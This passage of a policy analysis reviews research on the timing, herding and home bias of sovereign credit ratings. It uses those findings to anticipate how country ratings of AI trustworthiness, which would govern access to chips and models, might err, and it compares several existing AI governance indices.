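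D'Agostino and Lennkh also found that the previous period's judgement and the country's bond spread together predict the current judgement well. Lennkh and Moshammer (2018), in *An Analysis of the Degree, Changes and Source of Moody's Judgement*, extended the work to 74 countries. In the euro area, a one-point rise in a government's bond yield was associated with a rating more than 1.5 notches lower. Rating committees seem to look at the market, which brings back the disagreement between Mora and Ferri and colleagues over whether a spread is new information or partly an effect of earlier ratings.

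### What these crises cannot settle

In both regions, output, ratings and spreads all worsened within the same few months. The data look the same whether a downgrade caused spreads to rise or came just before bad news that did. There were too few countries to separate the two cases statistically, and nobody can observe what would have happened to South Korea in December 1997 if its rating had not been cut.

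The figures also changed. Greece had hidden the size of its deficit, so a researcher who uses the corrected statistics will find the agencies too generous before 2009, even though they had been partly misinformed. D'Agostino and Lennkh avoided this problem by using the statistics available at the time, but no dataset shows what analysts privately suspected.

Of the six countries in the two rating histories, Indonesia and Greece defaulted. Large official loans helped Thailand, South Korea, Portugal and Ireland pay their bondholders, so their speculative grades may still have been sound warnings. D'Agostino and Lennkh note that without help Portugal and Ireland might have deserved even lower ratings.

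In July 2012 the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Brůha and colleagues cite research showing that the crisis countries' spreads gradually fell back towards their old levels after 2012 while their ratings stayed low. If the promise caused that fall, investors' fear of what other investors would do must have accounted for a fair part of the earlier rise, as Calvo's model would suggest. This doesn't show that ratings created the fear. The ECB also used ratings to decide which bonds it accepted as security for loans to banks, so the harm from a downgrade depended partly on the ECB's own rules.

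### What to expect from an AI trust rating

The best-supported prediction is that raters of countries' AI trustworthiness will be slow to recognize problems. Economists who defend the credit rating agencies agree with those who criticize them that ratings were late in East Asia and, more than a decade later, in the euro area. The ratings were late partly because agencies were watching for the previous kind of crisis. AI raters could well be even later, because they won't have daily bond yields to alert them.

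Cuts of several notches at once are also well documented, but only in crises. In ordinary years most changes are one notch. The size of a cut would matter more for AI because a country's rating would determine its access tier, and so its permissions. If each tier were four notches wide, a one-notch cut would move about one country in four to a lower tier. A four-notch cut, like those Moody's made to Greece and Portugal, would always do so, and a five-notch cut, like Ireland's, would move about one country in four down two tiers.

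There is less evidence that public embarrassment drives the size of the cut. In Asia and Europe, the steep cuts came after the failure was obvious, which fits the idea but also fits an honest reassessment that came late. An AI rater that had vouched for a country would be under strong pressure to cut its rating after a smuggling scandal there. It might also mark down similar countries, as rating agencies did with India and Slovakia, but two small cuts are weak evidence for that.

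Nobody knows whether the cuts would be too harsh, because even with decades of economic statistics there is no agreement on how harsh the credit agencies were. For AI there would be no accepted figures from which to calculate the rating a country deserved, so neither a government contesting its rating nor anyone defending the rater could easily prove their case.

The disputed link from ratings to borrowing costs would matter less, because under access tiers the cutoff itself would end a country's access.

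Recovery would probably be slow. Lennkh and Moshammer found that Moody's cut ratings as public finances weakened but took roughly a year to raise them after the figures improved. If AI raters behaved the same way, a country that had hired its inspectors and closed its smuggling routes would spend that year with no access, or with less than it had earned.

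## Timing studies: whether rating agencies follow one another

In both East Asia and the euro area, the agencies were all late to cut ratings, then downgraded the same countries within months of each other. Economists have used the dates of rating changes to test whether agencies copy one another. If they do, one agency's mistake can end up in all three ratings.

### Three reasons for moving together

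Agencies may be reacting to the same news, which *Do rating agencies exhibit herding behaviour?* (Chen, Matousek and colleagues, 2019) calls spurious herding. When Greece sharply raised its deficit figure in October 2009, for example, any analyst would have considered a downgrade. If that were all, rating changes would bunch together after big news, in an order that depended on each agency's calendar and the speed of its committee. Once a researcher had accounted for the news, one agency's decision would not help predict another's.

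An agency may also learn from a rival's downgrade, because the rival has its own analysts and contacts. If so, the agency would downgrade after the rival even when the public figures had not changed, and it would respond most to agencies with a good record or special knowledge of the country.

The remaining reason is fear of standing alone, or reputational herding. Scharfstein and Stein modelled it in 1990 for investment managers. In their model, skilled managers tend to receive the same accurate information and so agree, while unskilled ones act on noise. Outsiders cannot see skill, so they take disagreement as a sign that someone lacks it. A manager may therefore follow colleagues despite contrary information, because a shared mistake does little harm to anyone's reputation. Among rating agencies, this would produce long periods without rating changes, then a run of changes once one agency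 acts. The effect should be strongest when the agencies are under public attack. Learning from other agencies also produces leaders and followers, so the dates of rating changes alone are a poor way to distinguish it from reputational herding.

### Five agencies, with and without the news

*Leads and lags in sovereign credit ratings* (Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2010) compared the big three agencies and two smaller Japanese ones using an ordered probit, a model that estimates the chances of a downgrade, no change or an upgrade. An agency was much more likely to downgrade a government that another agency had recently downgraded, and much less likely to upgrade it. S&P depended least on the others, and Moody's tended to move first in upgrades. The Japanese agencies usually followed the larger ones, but there was some evidence that they led Moody's in downgrades.

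All three explanations fit this pattern. Gomes (2015), in *Do credit rating agencies piggyback?*, points out that the early timing studies did not control for economic conditions, so they could not separate copying from a common response to news. Gomes used public figures, such as growth, debt and unemployment, to estimate the rating that each agency would normally give a country. Gomes then tested which better predicted an agency's rating changes: the gap between its rating and the estimate for that agency, or the gap between its rating and the estimates for its rivals. If only public information mattered, the gap with rivals' estimates should have added no predictive power. It did for Moody's and Fitch, though not clearly for S&P, while the agency's own gap was not statistically significant for any of them.

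A simpler version of the test indicates the size of the effect. When Moody's rated a country AA, the chance of an upgrade within a year was 8.5% if its rivals agreed and 17.7% if they were one notch higher. For a BBB country, the chance of a Moody's downgrade rose from 2.0% to 5.5% if Moody's was one notch above its rivals. These estimates come from only 34 Moody's downgrades, all before the euro crisis.

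Gomes also looked at daily data from that crisis, using bond yields and share prices as proxies for news not yet reflected in the economic statistics. All three agencies still responded to their rivals' outlooks. S&P and Fitch were more likely to downgrade a country if a competitor had done so in the previous six months, but Moody's was not. Shared news therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, unless the agencies shared information that the market did not have.

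### How a second agency can add nothing

It is sensible for a rating agency to learn from a rival, but doing so can leave the public with less evidence than it thinks it has. In Gomes's model, an agency pays for each piece of evidence and wants its rating to be accurate. If it can see a rival's rating, it weights that rating according to how much evidence is behind it and collects less itself.

Suppose an agency working alone would collect t pieces of evidence, and that the cost of collecting evidence rises with the amount raised to the power α. Two identical agencies that share the work equally will together collect

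T = t × 2^((α − 1)/(α + 1))

If every piece of evidence costs the same (α = 1) and t is 100, two agencies collect 50 pieces each, so the total is still 100. They also publish the same rating, although neither is lazy or afraid in the model. A reader who takes their agreement as independent confirmation will think the rating rests on 200 pieces of evidence. If each further piece costs less as an agency gathers more, say with α at 0.6, the total falls to about 84, so adding an agency leaves the country less closely watched. With α at 2, the total rises to about 126.

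### A different leader in each country

Chen and colleagues suspected that averages over many countries were hiding differences. They took monthly ratings of 35 countries and, for each country and each pair of agencies, estimated

tendency of Y to change its rating this month = a × (X's change last month) + b × (Y's own change last month) + error

A positive a means that Y follows X. When they put all the countries into one regression, every agency appeared to follow every other. Their tests rejected the assumption that countries were alike, and separate regressions gave this picture:

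| Pair | Countries tested | One clear leader | Each follows the other | Neither follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch and Moody's | 24 | Moody's 4, Fitch 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Fitch and S&P | 28 | S&P 8, Fitch 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Moody's and S&P | 23 | S&P 11, Moody's 2 | 3 | 7 |

S&P led both rivals in Ecuador, Ireland, Jamaica and Portugal, Fitch led both in Iceland and Russia, and Moody's led both in Cyprus. In 11 of the 35 countries, no agency followed another, but in all of those except Brazil, results were missing for at least one pair of agencies. The findings are unlikely to be due to chance, because chance alone should have produced some countries where an agency moved significantly against its rival's last change, and there were none.

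Chen and colleagues then asked whether agencies were following on purpose. They reasoned that an agency unsure of its own judgement would copy more when critics were watching, so they compared the periods before and after June 2007, as the global financial crisis began. They conclude that where the relationship changed, it typically moved towards following S&P. Their results are more mixed, with ten increases and seven decreases among the 17 significant changes in how closely Fitch or Moody's followed S&P.

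The regressions also do not control for economic news. In a crisis, bad news arrives in consecutive months, so an agency whose committee always takes a month longer to decide will look like a follower even if its analysts never read a rival's report. Because ratings seldom change, each country's result depends on a handful of months.

### Mortgage securities

The market for American mortgage securities offers far more cases. In *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies*, Lugo, Croce and Faff (2014) studied 9,242 securities backed by subprime home loans, each downgraded or put on a negative watchlist by at least one of the big three agencies between June 2007 and July 2011. They used a hazard model, which estimates how quickly an event happens to cases that have not yet experienced it, and how that speed changes when another event occurs.

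Fitch moved first on average, but a downgrade by Moody's sped up S&P's downgrades more than a downgrade by Fitch did, and the reverse was true for Moody's. Neither Moody's nor S&P moved faster when Fitch already had a lower rating, but all three agencies moved faster when Moody's or S&P had the lower one.

This is better evidence that agencies pay attention to their rivals than the studies of government ratings offer, because shared news alone doesn't easily explain why an earlier warning would count for less when it comes from Fitch. Lugo and colleagues attribute the difference to Fitch's weaker reputation. But they also cite research finding that Fitch's government ratings are slightly less accurate than those of the other two agencies, and an agency that was only trying to learn would also give less weight to a less accurate rival. Mortgage securities were also opaque and numerous, so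 a rival's opinion was more useful than it would be for a government with published accounts.

### The cost of moving first

An agency that downgrades a government before its competitors do may lose a customer. In *First-mover disadvantage*, Klusak, Kraemer and Vu (2022) looked for this effect in the ratings of 102 governments from January 2000 to January 2019. Moritz Kraemer seems to have inside knowledge of the business, since the references in Chen and colleagues list an M. Kraemer as a co-author of S&P's 2011 method for rating governments.

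The study first identified turning points, at which all three agencies changed a country's rating in the same direction within five years, after a long stable period or a run of changes in the opposite direction.

| First to move | Downgrades (55 cases) | Upgrades (65 cases) | Downgrades out of investment grade (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 62% | 43% | 80% |
| Moody's | 24% | 29% | 20% |
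| Fitch | 15% | 28% | 0% |

When they followed another agency, Fitch took a median of 210 days to catch up with the leader and Moody's took 364. That is slow for copying, and review calendars explain some of the delay. European rules require agencies to publish, each December, up to three dates on which they may change a government's rating in the coming year. If two agencies each reviewed a country once a year on independently chosen dates, they would act on the same news four months apart on average, even if neither looked at the other. But if only calendars mattered, each agency would be first about a third of the time. S&P was first more often than that, so it seems to have been quicker to downgrade.

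Klusak and colleagues' sample includes only cases in which all three agencies eventually downgraded. It therefore cannot show how often agencies decline to follow a rival, and it exaggerates how much one downgrade prompts another. They report that a Moody's downgrade was 225% more likely after one by S&P, but in this sample Moody's was certain to downgrade later whenever S&P went first.

The measure of commercial cost was lost contracts, meaning cases where S&P withdrew a rating at the government's request or kept publishing it without being paid. A downgrade by S&P raised the probability of a lost contract three years later by 2.4 percentage points. The increase was 3.3 points for governments owing less than $100 billion, and there was no detectable effect for larger borrowers.

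Klusak and colleagues present the 2.4 points as what the first mover loses for each notch it cuts from a rating. Kraemer, Klusak and Vu's working-paper version, *First-mover disadvantage* (2020), is even more explicit that the figure applies to first-mover downgrades. The regression supports a weaker claim. Its downgrade variable records only whether S&P cut the rating, not by how many notches. A separate variable for cuts in which S&P went first had no statistically significant effect, and its sign was the opposite of what their claim implies. Comparable records for Moody's and Fitch are not widely available, so nobody knows whether an agency loses less by following than by leading.

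There are also few lost contracts to study. Klusak and colleagues list 22, and most date from one day in February 2011, when S&P announced which of its ratings were unsolicited. The announcement included Germany, which has S&P's top grade, so not every contract can have been lost in response to a downgrade.

The study suggests that downgrades can lose an agency customers, especially small ones. The fee for rating a government is minor, but agencies rarely rate companies in a country whose government they do not rate, and governments control some of the biggest borrowers. Saudi Arabia cancelled its contract with S&P after S&P downgraded it before other agencies did, and in April 2019 the state oil company, Saudi Aramco, left S&P out of the ratings for its $12 billion bond. S&P still moved first on most downgrades over the whole period.

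### Motive

Gomes concedes that the results fit several motives. An agency that notices a gap between its rating and its rivals' may recheck its work and find a real mistake. It may also copy its rivals to save effort, or because it worries that companies will avoid the harshest agency. Each motive leads to the same rating change on about the same date, and the committee discussions that could show which one applied are private.

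Timing studies can't detect what might be the most damaging form of herding. If every agency doubted a country but none wanted to be the first to say so, there would be no rating change to time. The agencies gave few warnings before the Asian crisis, which could mean that they were waiting for one another, or just that they were all watching the wrong figures.

### Independent raters with the same evidence

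Agencies could make the same mistakes without looking at each other's ratings, because they use the same data. Kelly shows that judgements about institutions make up roughly 20% to 30% of the initial assessment at each of the big three. At Fitch, an average of the World Bank's governance indicators has a weight of 22% in the rating model. Moody's also relies on these indicators, while S&P says only that sources such as the World Bank may inform its analysis. If the indicators overstate the quality of a country's courts, at least two agencies are likely to overstate it too. The World Bank warned in November 2024 against using the indicators to assess credit.

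Greece's false deficit figures misled all the agencies at once.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each rater scores countries from 0 to 100 and its scores have a standard error of 10 points. Let s be the share of the error variance that comes from evidence all the raters use, with the rest independent. The average of k raters then has a standard error of

10 × √(s + (1 − s)/k)

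| Number of raters | Nothing shared | Half shared | 80% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 9.1 |

Adding raters reduces only the part of the error that they do not share. If half of the error variance is shared, the average of ten raters is less accurate than the average of two fully independent ones, which has an error of 7.1.

### Several AI raters

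The credit record suggests that several raters of countries' AI trustworthiness would provide less independent confirmation than their number implies, making them a weaker safeguard against one rater's mistakes. The problem would probably be worse for AI because the raters would rely on the same few sources. Much of the evidence on smuggled chips would come from American customs and intelligence agencies. Only a few developers could say who had misused their models, and only a few institutes have the skill to test those models.

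Suppose an intelligence service reports that a government is tolerating chip smuggling, and such reports are wrong one time in five. If three raters each relied on an independent source of that quality, all three would be wrong together less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). If all three relied on the same report, they would all be wrong 20% of the time, though their agreement would look just as damning for the country.

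Secrecy would complicate ratings of AI trustworthiness in a way that credit raters mostly avoid. One rater might downgrade a country after a confidential briefing. Another rater who had the same briefing could not know that the first had relied on it, and might reasonably count the downgrade as extra evidence. The briefing would then count twice, and a third rater could count it three times, even if all of them were honestly trying to learn from each other.

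An AI rater might also be punished for moving first, though in a different way. It would need a country's cooperation to inspect data centres there, and a government that felt wronged could turn the inspectors away. Small countries would have less power to punish the rater if chip suppliers, rather than the countries it graded, paid it, but a rater with no inspectors inside a country would depend even more on what others told it.

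Dates would help little in detecting any of this. Klusak and colleagues found only 55 shared negative changes in 19 years, about three a year across 102 countries, so AI raters would need many years to build a comparable history.

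## Cross-country comparisons: whether ratings favour the rater's home country and its friends

The three largest rating agencies are American and usually give a country similar grades. Agencies from different countries can disagree far more. *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017) shows that in June 2013 Moody's gave the United States its top grade, while the Beijing agency Dagong gave it an A, five notches lower. Dagong also rated China AAA, three notches above the average of the other agencies. Economists have used such disagreements to test whether agencies favour their own country and its friends. Rankings of how countries govern AI allow a rougher version of this comparison, because they too are made in different places, including Beijing and South Africa.

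### What public figures can explain

Later studies followed the approach of Cantor and Packer, who tested in 1996 how well a few public indicators could reproduce Moody's and S&P's sovereign ratings. *Bias or ignorance?* (Dähler, 2020) lists the eight they used: income per head, growth, inflation, the government budget, the external balance, foreign debt, level of development and default history. Together these explained more than 90% of the variation in ratings, with a typical error of about 1.2 notches.

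To look for favouritism, a researcher adds a term for the tie between the agency's home country and the country it is rating:

rating = β × tie + γ × economic figures + δ × political figures + agency's usual level + month's usual level + error

The tie might be 1 when an agency rates its own country and 0 otherwise. β is then the number of extra notches the agency gives its own country over a foreign government with the same figures.

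Those extra notches may have an innocent explanation. Other countries' central banks hold much of their reserves in dollars, so the US government can keep borrowing in conditions where another government with the same debt could not. If the regression has no measure of this advantage, it shows up as an unexplained bonus for the United States, which looks like home bias because the big agencies are American. An unmeasured weakness can likewise make a fair rating look like prejudice against a country, for example when analysts know that its tax office is corrupt but no statistic records it.

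Comparing several agencies' grades for the same country removes most of this problem. Dagong's analysts also know about the dollar, so it cannot explain why American agencies rate the United States higher than Dagong does, unless the agencies disagree about how much it matters. But the comparison cannot show which agency is right. Under Loussouarn and Vasse's definition, a deviation counts as bias only if it is both systematic and wrong, and these regressions test only whether it is systematic.

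### About one notch for the home country

Fuchs and Gehring collected monthly ratings of 143 governments by nine agencies based in six countries, from January 1990 to June 2013. They converted the grades to a 21-point scale, where AAA is 21 and each point is one notch. At the end of the period, seven of eight home countries got the higher grade from their home agencies.

| Home country | Home agencies' average | Other agencies' average | Difference |
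|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20.5 | 17.4 | +3.1 |
| China | 21 | 18 | +3.0 |
| Cyprus | 7 | 4.4 | +2.6 |
| France | 21 | 19.9 | +1.1 |
| United States | 20.7 | 19.8 | +0.9 |
| Canada | 21 | 20.7 | +0.3 |
| Germany | 21 | 20.9 | +0.1 |
| Kuwait | 18 | 19 | −1.0 |

France and Kuwait are on the list because a French company held half of Fitch and Kuwaiti investors owned Capital Intelligence, which is based in Cyprus.

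Fuchs and Gehring then controlled for about twenty economic and political measures, which alone explained 86% of the variation in ratings. Agencies still rated their home countries 0.95 of a notch higher than these measures predicted. From September 2008, when the global financial crisis became acute, the advantage was 1.7 notches. In their strictest test, which compared different agencies' grades for the same country in the same year, the advantage was 0.70 of a notch and very unlikely to be due to chance.

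Some favouritism towards the home country does not show up in ratings because they stop at AAA. The German agency Feri gave Germany AAA throughout, and Germany would have earned a higher grade on Feri's own criteria if one existed, so any extra favour could not raise the rating. In a statistical model designed for capped scales, ratings by Feri, Fitch, Moody's, S&P and the Japan Credit Rating Agency all showed a significant home advantage.

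The main reservation is the small number of cases. Each agency has one home country, so tens of thousands of monthly ratings provide only nine pairs of agency and home country, five of which involve the United States or Japan. Few of these countries have had a default that could show whether the home or foreign agencies were right. Cyprus defaulted in 2013, and the foreign agencies' much lower grades had been the better warning. One small country's default is not enough to show whether American or Chinese agencies rate their own governments too generously.

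### Language, banks and allies

The same method can test whether an agency favours countries that resemble its home country or do business with it. The table gives Fuchs and Gehring's estimates in notches.

| Tie to the agency's home country | Main estimate | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Same official language | +0.74 | +0.15, could be chance |
| 20 points more linguistic distance | −0.42 | −0.22 |
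| 10 percentage points more of home banks' foreign exposure | +0.38 | +0.23, borderline |
| Larger share of home country's exports | None detectable | None detectable |
| Closer agreement in United Nations votes | None detectable | None detectable |

Linguistic distance measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how different the languages of two people drawn at random from two countries are on average. The United States is 79 points from the Netherlands and 99 from China. After September 2008, that 20-point difference was associated with a rating about half a notch lower for China, other things equal.

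Once Fuchs and Gehring included language in their regression, the home advantage disappeared, and they conclude that familiarity is the main reason for it. That conclusion goes a little further than the data allow. Every home pair shares a language, and there are only nine such pairs, so the regression has little data to separate the effect of being the home country from the effect of a shared language. The effect of language on ratings of foreign countries is better supported, because it draws on hundreds of pairs and holds up in the strictest test.

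Bank exposure is the share of home banks' foreign risk that lies in the country the agency is rating. In January 2009 Ireland accounted for 5.5% of German banks' foreign exposure, which by the crisis-period estimate would add about a quarter of a notch to a German agency's rating of Ireland. The effect is concentrated among lower-rated countries, including those around the investment-grade line, and fades among the best-rated. Banks may influence ratings because they own shares in many agencies and because analysts may hope to work for a bank one day. But the effect could also arise without pressure from banks, since they lend more to countries they have good reason to trust, and a home agency could share that information. The exposure figures leave out China and Cyprus and begin only in 2005.

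Political alliances had the least consistent effect. Agreement in United Nations votes made no difference over the whole period, but it was associated with higher ratings after September 2008. American agencies seemed to favour recipients of US military aid in some versions of the test, but the pattern did not hold when Fuchs and Gehring examined each agency separately. They call the evidence "at best weak". Ethnic and racial distance had no effect. By contrast, Yalta and Yalta (2018), as summarised by Loussouarn and Vasse, concluded that the big three favour the United States and, to a lesser extent, its economic and military partners.

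### Better information or a kinder reading

A home agency might rate its country higher because it knows more about it. Fuchs and Gehring found almost no evidence of this. Home agencies seemed to change their grades later than foreign ones, though better information should have let them act earlier. The penalty for linguistic distance was no smaller when an agency had an office in the country, or after controlling for how much data the country's government published.

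They favour another explanation, which is that analysts trust familiar countries more and so interpret the same evidence more optimistically. They tested it with a survey that asks Germans to rate their trust in people from other European countries on a four-point scale. An extra tenth of a point of trust was associated with a Feri rating about half a notch higher, and once the regression included trust, language no longer had a detectable effect. The result covers one agency and a limited set of European countries, so it supports the explanation without establishing it. Agencies also marked down foreign countries more than their home country for government debt and current account deficits.

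### Hidden debts and swap lines

Dähler argues that Fuchs and Gehring missed a political bias because their figures left out central bank swap lines and debt, unrecorded in official statistics, that developing countries owe to Chinese state lenders. A swap line is an agreement by which one central bank lends its currency to another. China's central bank had signed such agreements with 35 others, worth nearly $500 billion in total. Dähler predicts that controlling for both the debt and the swap lines will show that agencies favour their home country's allies.

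This remains a prediction, because library closures during the Covid-19 pandemic kept Dähler from the ratings data. The 2020 paper describes planned regressions but reports no results, and its examples are suggestive at most. American agencies rated Israel two or three notches higher than Dagong did, as the theory predicts, but Fitch and Dagong both gave Japan, another American ally, an A.

Hidden debt could bias the results in either direction. Suppose a government has public debts of 60% of GDP and owes Chinese lenders another 15% that no statistic shows. An American agency that knows about the extra debt rates the country a notch lower. A regression that includes only the 60% would attribute that notch to the country's friendship with China, so adding the missing debt would make the American agency look less political. Adding it could make Dagong look more political, if a markdown for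 the hidden debt had been cancelling out a favour. Swap lines are also ambiguous, because they give a government foreign currency to pay its creditors. A higher grade for a country with a Chinese swap line may therefore be correct, and only a larger bonus from Dagong than from other agencies would suggest favouritism.

### Whether Africa pays a penalty

African governments have complained most persistently of bias. They say that the big three have few staff in Africa, pay too little attention to local conditions and downgraded African countries too harshly during the pandemic. Sub-Saharan African ratings average between B- and B, against about BB in most other developing regions. Loussouarn and Vasse counted more years with downgrades than with upgrades in the region between 1990 and 2023.

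| Agency | Downgrades per upgrade, world | Advanced economies | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch | 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Moody's | 0.95 | 0.66 | 3.92 |
| S&P | 0.90 | 0.64 | 2.47 |

In 2020, 55% of rated countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one downgrade, compared with 16% of advanced economies, although advanced economies generally had deeper recessions and took on more debt. This difference may still be fair, because ratings assess a government's ability to repay its debt. Many African governments depend on commodity exports and can lose access to bond markets quickly, so a smaller shock could reduce that ability more.

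Defaults offer a more direct test. If African governments rated B default less often than other governments rated B, the agencies have been rating Africa too low. Loussouarn and Vasse found that default rates in sub-Saharan Africa were often below the world average for the same grade, while Latin America's were almost always above it. This suggests that the agencies have been too hard on Africa and too easy on Latin America, but only 9 of the 51 defaults in the data were African, and many African governments defaulted before any agency rated them. Thirty-one African countries received relief under the international programme for heavily indebted poor countries that began in 1996. Agencies hold old defaults against a country, so these defaults can lower its rating today even though they are missing from the record of rated defaults. Loussouarn and Vasse decline to call the pattern bias, and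 there are too few defaults in the data to show that it is.

Regression studies disagree about whether agencies rate developing countries or particular regions too harshly. Mutize and Nkhalamba (2021) found that agencies give economic growth less weight in Africa, where many countries grow fast. Tennant, Tracey and King (2020) found that developing countries must improve more than rich ones to earn an upgrade. Jin, Hou and Yang (2025) compared ratings with market prices from 1993 to 2022 and concluded that S&P and Moody's overstated the risk of developing countries. But Yalta and Yalta found no significant penalty against any region, and Lysenko (2025) found none against sub-Saharan Africa after accounting for income and the quality of institutions.

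Lysenko also questions whether agencies should give income and institutions so much weight, and much of the dispute depends on the answer. If every agency overrates the importance of income per head, all poor countries get grades that are too low, whatever continent they are on. A regression that holds income constant will then correctly show no regional bias, even though African governments are still paying too much interest.

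Any estimate of what the penalty costs a country depends on the model used to choose the grade that country should have had. If a government has $10 billion of bonds and each notch costs it half a percentage point in interest, a supposed one-notch penalty comes to $50 million a year. If the model's grade is one notch too high, the estimate includes $50 million a year that no agency caused.

Missing data make a fair grade even harder to determine. Moody's and S&P count the completeness and timeliness of official statistics when they score a country's institutions, and Fitch may lower a rating where there are gaps. This is prudent, but it penalises a well-run government that cannot afford a good statistics office. Agencies may have added to the problem, since research by Ferri and Liu suggests that they invest less in studying countries that bring them little revenue.

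### The case for judgement

In its published method, Fitch defends the use of judgement because "no quantitative model can fully capture all relevant influences on sovereign creditworthiness". The agencies also describe their ratings as opinions on relative risk, which no formula determines in advance. Both points are fair, so a gap between a rating and a model's prediction does not always reflect prejudice. An analyst who has spent a week in a finance ministry may well know things that a table of indicators leaves out.

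The defence works less well against Fuchs and Gehring's result. Good judgement should find roughly the same hidden strengths and weaknesses wherever the agency has its headquarters, so it does not explain why a country's unexplained notches depend on how close its language is to the one spoken at head office. The defence would be more convincing if the judgement had helped to predict defaults, but Vernazza and Nielsen found that it did not.

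### Four rankings of AI governance

Several research groups rank countries on how they govern AI, though none of these rankings determines access to chips or models. In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 40 countries on 43 indicators covering how developed their AI is, the conditions in which they govern it, their laws and strategies, and the results. The researchers work at institutes in Beijing, including one in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Chinese state science programmes funded the work. China came first and the United States second.

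The United States led the first edition, which covered only 14 countries, with a score slightly above 70, while China scored 68.5, according to Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024). Zeng and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the repeal of Executive Order 14110, the main American order on AI safety, and to steadier policy in China.

Home bias alone doesn't explain why Zeng's team ranked China first in July. In February the team had published another ranking of 40 countries, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which put the United States first with 76.0, the United Kingdom second with 74.6 and China third with 72.7. The team's home country was the same both times, so something else moved China from third to first.

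A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai released a ranking of 40 countries in July 2026. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), a news article, says that the centre placed the United States first and China second on a combination of capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. China's best score was for inclusiveness. The centre ranked China below its main rival even though the Chinese central government and the city of Shanghai both back the centre.

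The largest of these projects is based in South Africa and funded mainly by Canadian and British government bodies. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed whether the governments of 135 countries protect people from harm by AI. Norway came first, the United States 27th and China 42nd. South Africa came 77th, so the ranking shows no obvious favour to the home country. The main funders' countries, Britain and Canada, came 7th and 25th.

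| Country | AGILE Index 2025 (40 countries) | Global Index for AI Safety 2025 (40) | Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1st | 3rd | 42nd |
| United States | 2nd | 1st | 27th |
| United Kingdom | High in all four groups | 2nd | 7th |
| Singapore | High in all four groups | 6th | 40th |
| South Korea | Governance ahead of AI development | 4th | 37th |
| Canada | Governance ahead of AI development | 7th | 25th |
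| France | Governance ahead of AI development | 8th | 4th |
| Ireland | AI development ahead of governance | 29th | 3rd |
| India | Lower in all four groups | 15th | 46th |
| South Africa | Lower in all four groups | 24th | 77th |

### How design decides the order

Most of the spread in that table comes from what each team chose to count. The AGILE Index includes research output and computing infrastructure, which favours the two largest AI powers. Adams and colleagues give no credit for having strong AI. They give 60% of the weight to government policy, 10% to civil society work and 30% to general conditions such as the rule of law, labour rights and access to public information, measured with other organisations' data.

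In the published scores, the United States finished 9.8 points ahead of China overall, and about 7.3 of those points came from the general conditions. On policy the two nearly tied, with 51.1 for the United States and 50.9 for China. A reader who thinks that general conditions such as labour rights have little to do with AI safety would see the two countries as close.

Adams and colleagues also deduct points when they find credible evidence that a government uses AI in dangerous ways, such as social scoring or mass facial recognition in public places. They deduct 4% of the score for one category of misuse and 10% for four or more. The published figures imply that China and the Netherlands each lost the full 10% and the United States lost 7%. Without any deductions, the Netherlands would have come first and Norway third. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a government engaged in serious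 violations can still score fairly well. Capping the deduction at 10% is defensible for an index of policy, but a supplier deciding whom to trust with a frontier model would surely want misuse to count for more.

Zeng's team ranks Ireland 29th, while Adams and colleagues rank it 3rd, and much of the difference has to do with law. Zeng's team looked for national AI safety institutes, and Ireland had none. Adams and colleagues score binding law above guidelines, and the European Union's AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained between the two editions of their ranking. Their top ten countries are all European.

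Smaller choices also affect scores. To score international participation, the *Global Index for AI Safety* counts how many of ten declarations and meetings a country joined. China joined seven and Japan six. But three of the ten were meetings in one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and China took part in all three and Japan in none. Counting the series once would give Japan six out of eight and China five. The index also credits Argentina with a safety institution for its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the Argentine government had announced as a tool against cybercrime.

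A rating formula can explicitly reward alliances. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes a score for international participation with three equal parts. Members of the OECD's partnership on AI get ten out of ten on one part, and countries in the Friends Group of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began, get ten out of ten on another. A country outside both groups can get at most a third of the points for international participation, however safely it handles AI. This may be reasonable, since membership brings commitments, but it rewards belonging to a particular circle of governments.

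None of this measures home bias, because the AI teams measure different things with different weights, and three of the four rankings that include both China and the United States come from China. Fuchs and Gehring could compare agencies because all nine graded the risk of default on nearly the same scale. A proper test would have teams from several countries fill in the same questionnaire about the same governments. The comparison does show how much depends on an index's design. If a supplier gave access to the top 30 countries in Adams and colleagues' index, Hungary and Romania would get in and South Korea and Singapore would not.

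### Where bias would enter an AI trust rating

Judging by the credit record, familiarity is the first source of bias to look for. Much of the evidence on how a country handles AI would be a matter of judgement, such as whether inspectors take their work seriously or whether an official's assurances are sincere. Analysts would rely on translations for some countries and on personal acquaintance for others, and on Fuchs and Gehring's evidence they would probably judge familiar countries more favourably without meaning to. Opening local offices may not help, since it did not help the credit agencies. Adams and colleagues used researchers in each country who could read its laws in the original, which deals with the translation problem, but researchers grading their own government may be biased for or against it.

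Even one notch of favour would put some countries into a better access tier than they deserved.

There is also reasonable evidence that commercial exposure biases ratings. In AI, the equivalent of German banks' exposure to Ireland would be a chipmaker or cloud company with billions invested in another country's data centres, where a downgrade could cut off supplies. Such a company would have strong reasons to argue for a generous grade, and a rater that sold it other services would have reasons to listen. The pressure could be stronger than in credit, because banks spread their exposure over many countries, while there are few large data centres.

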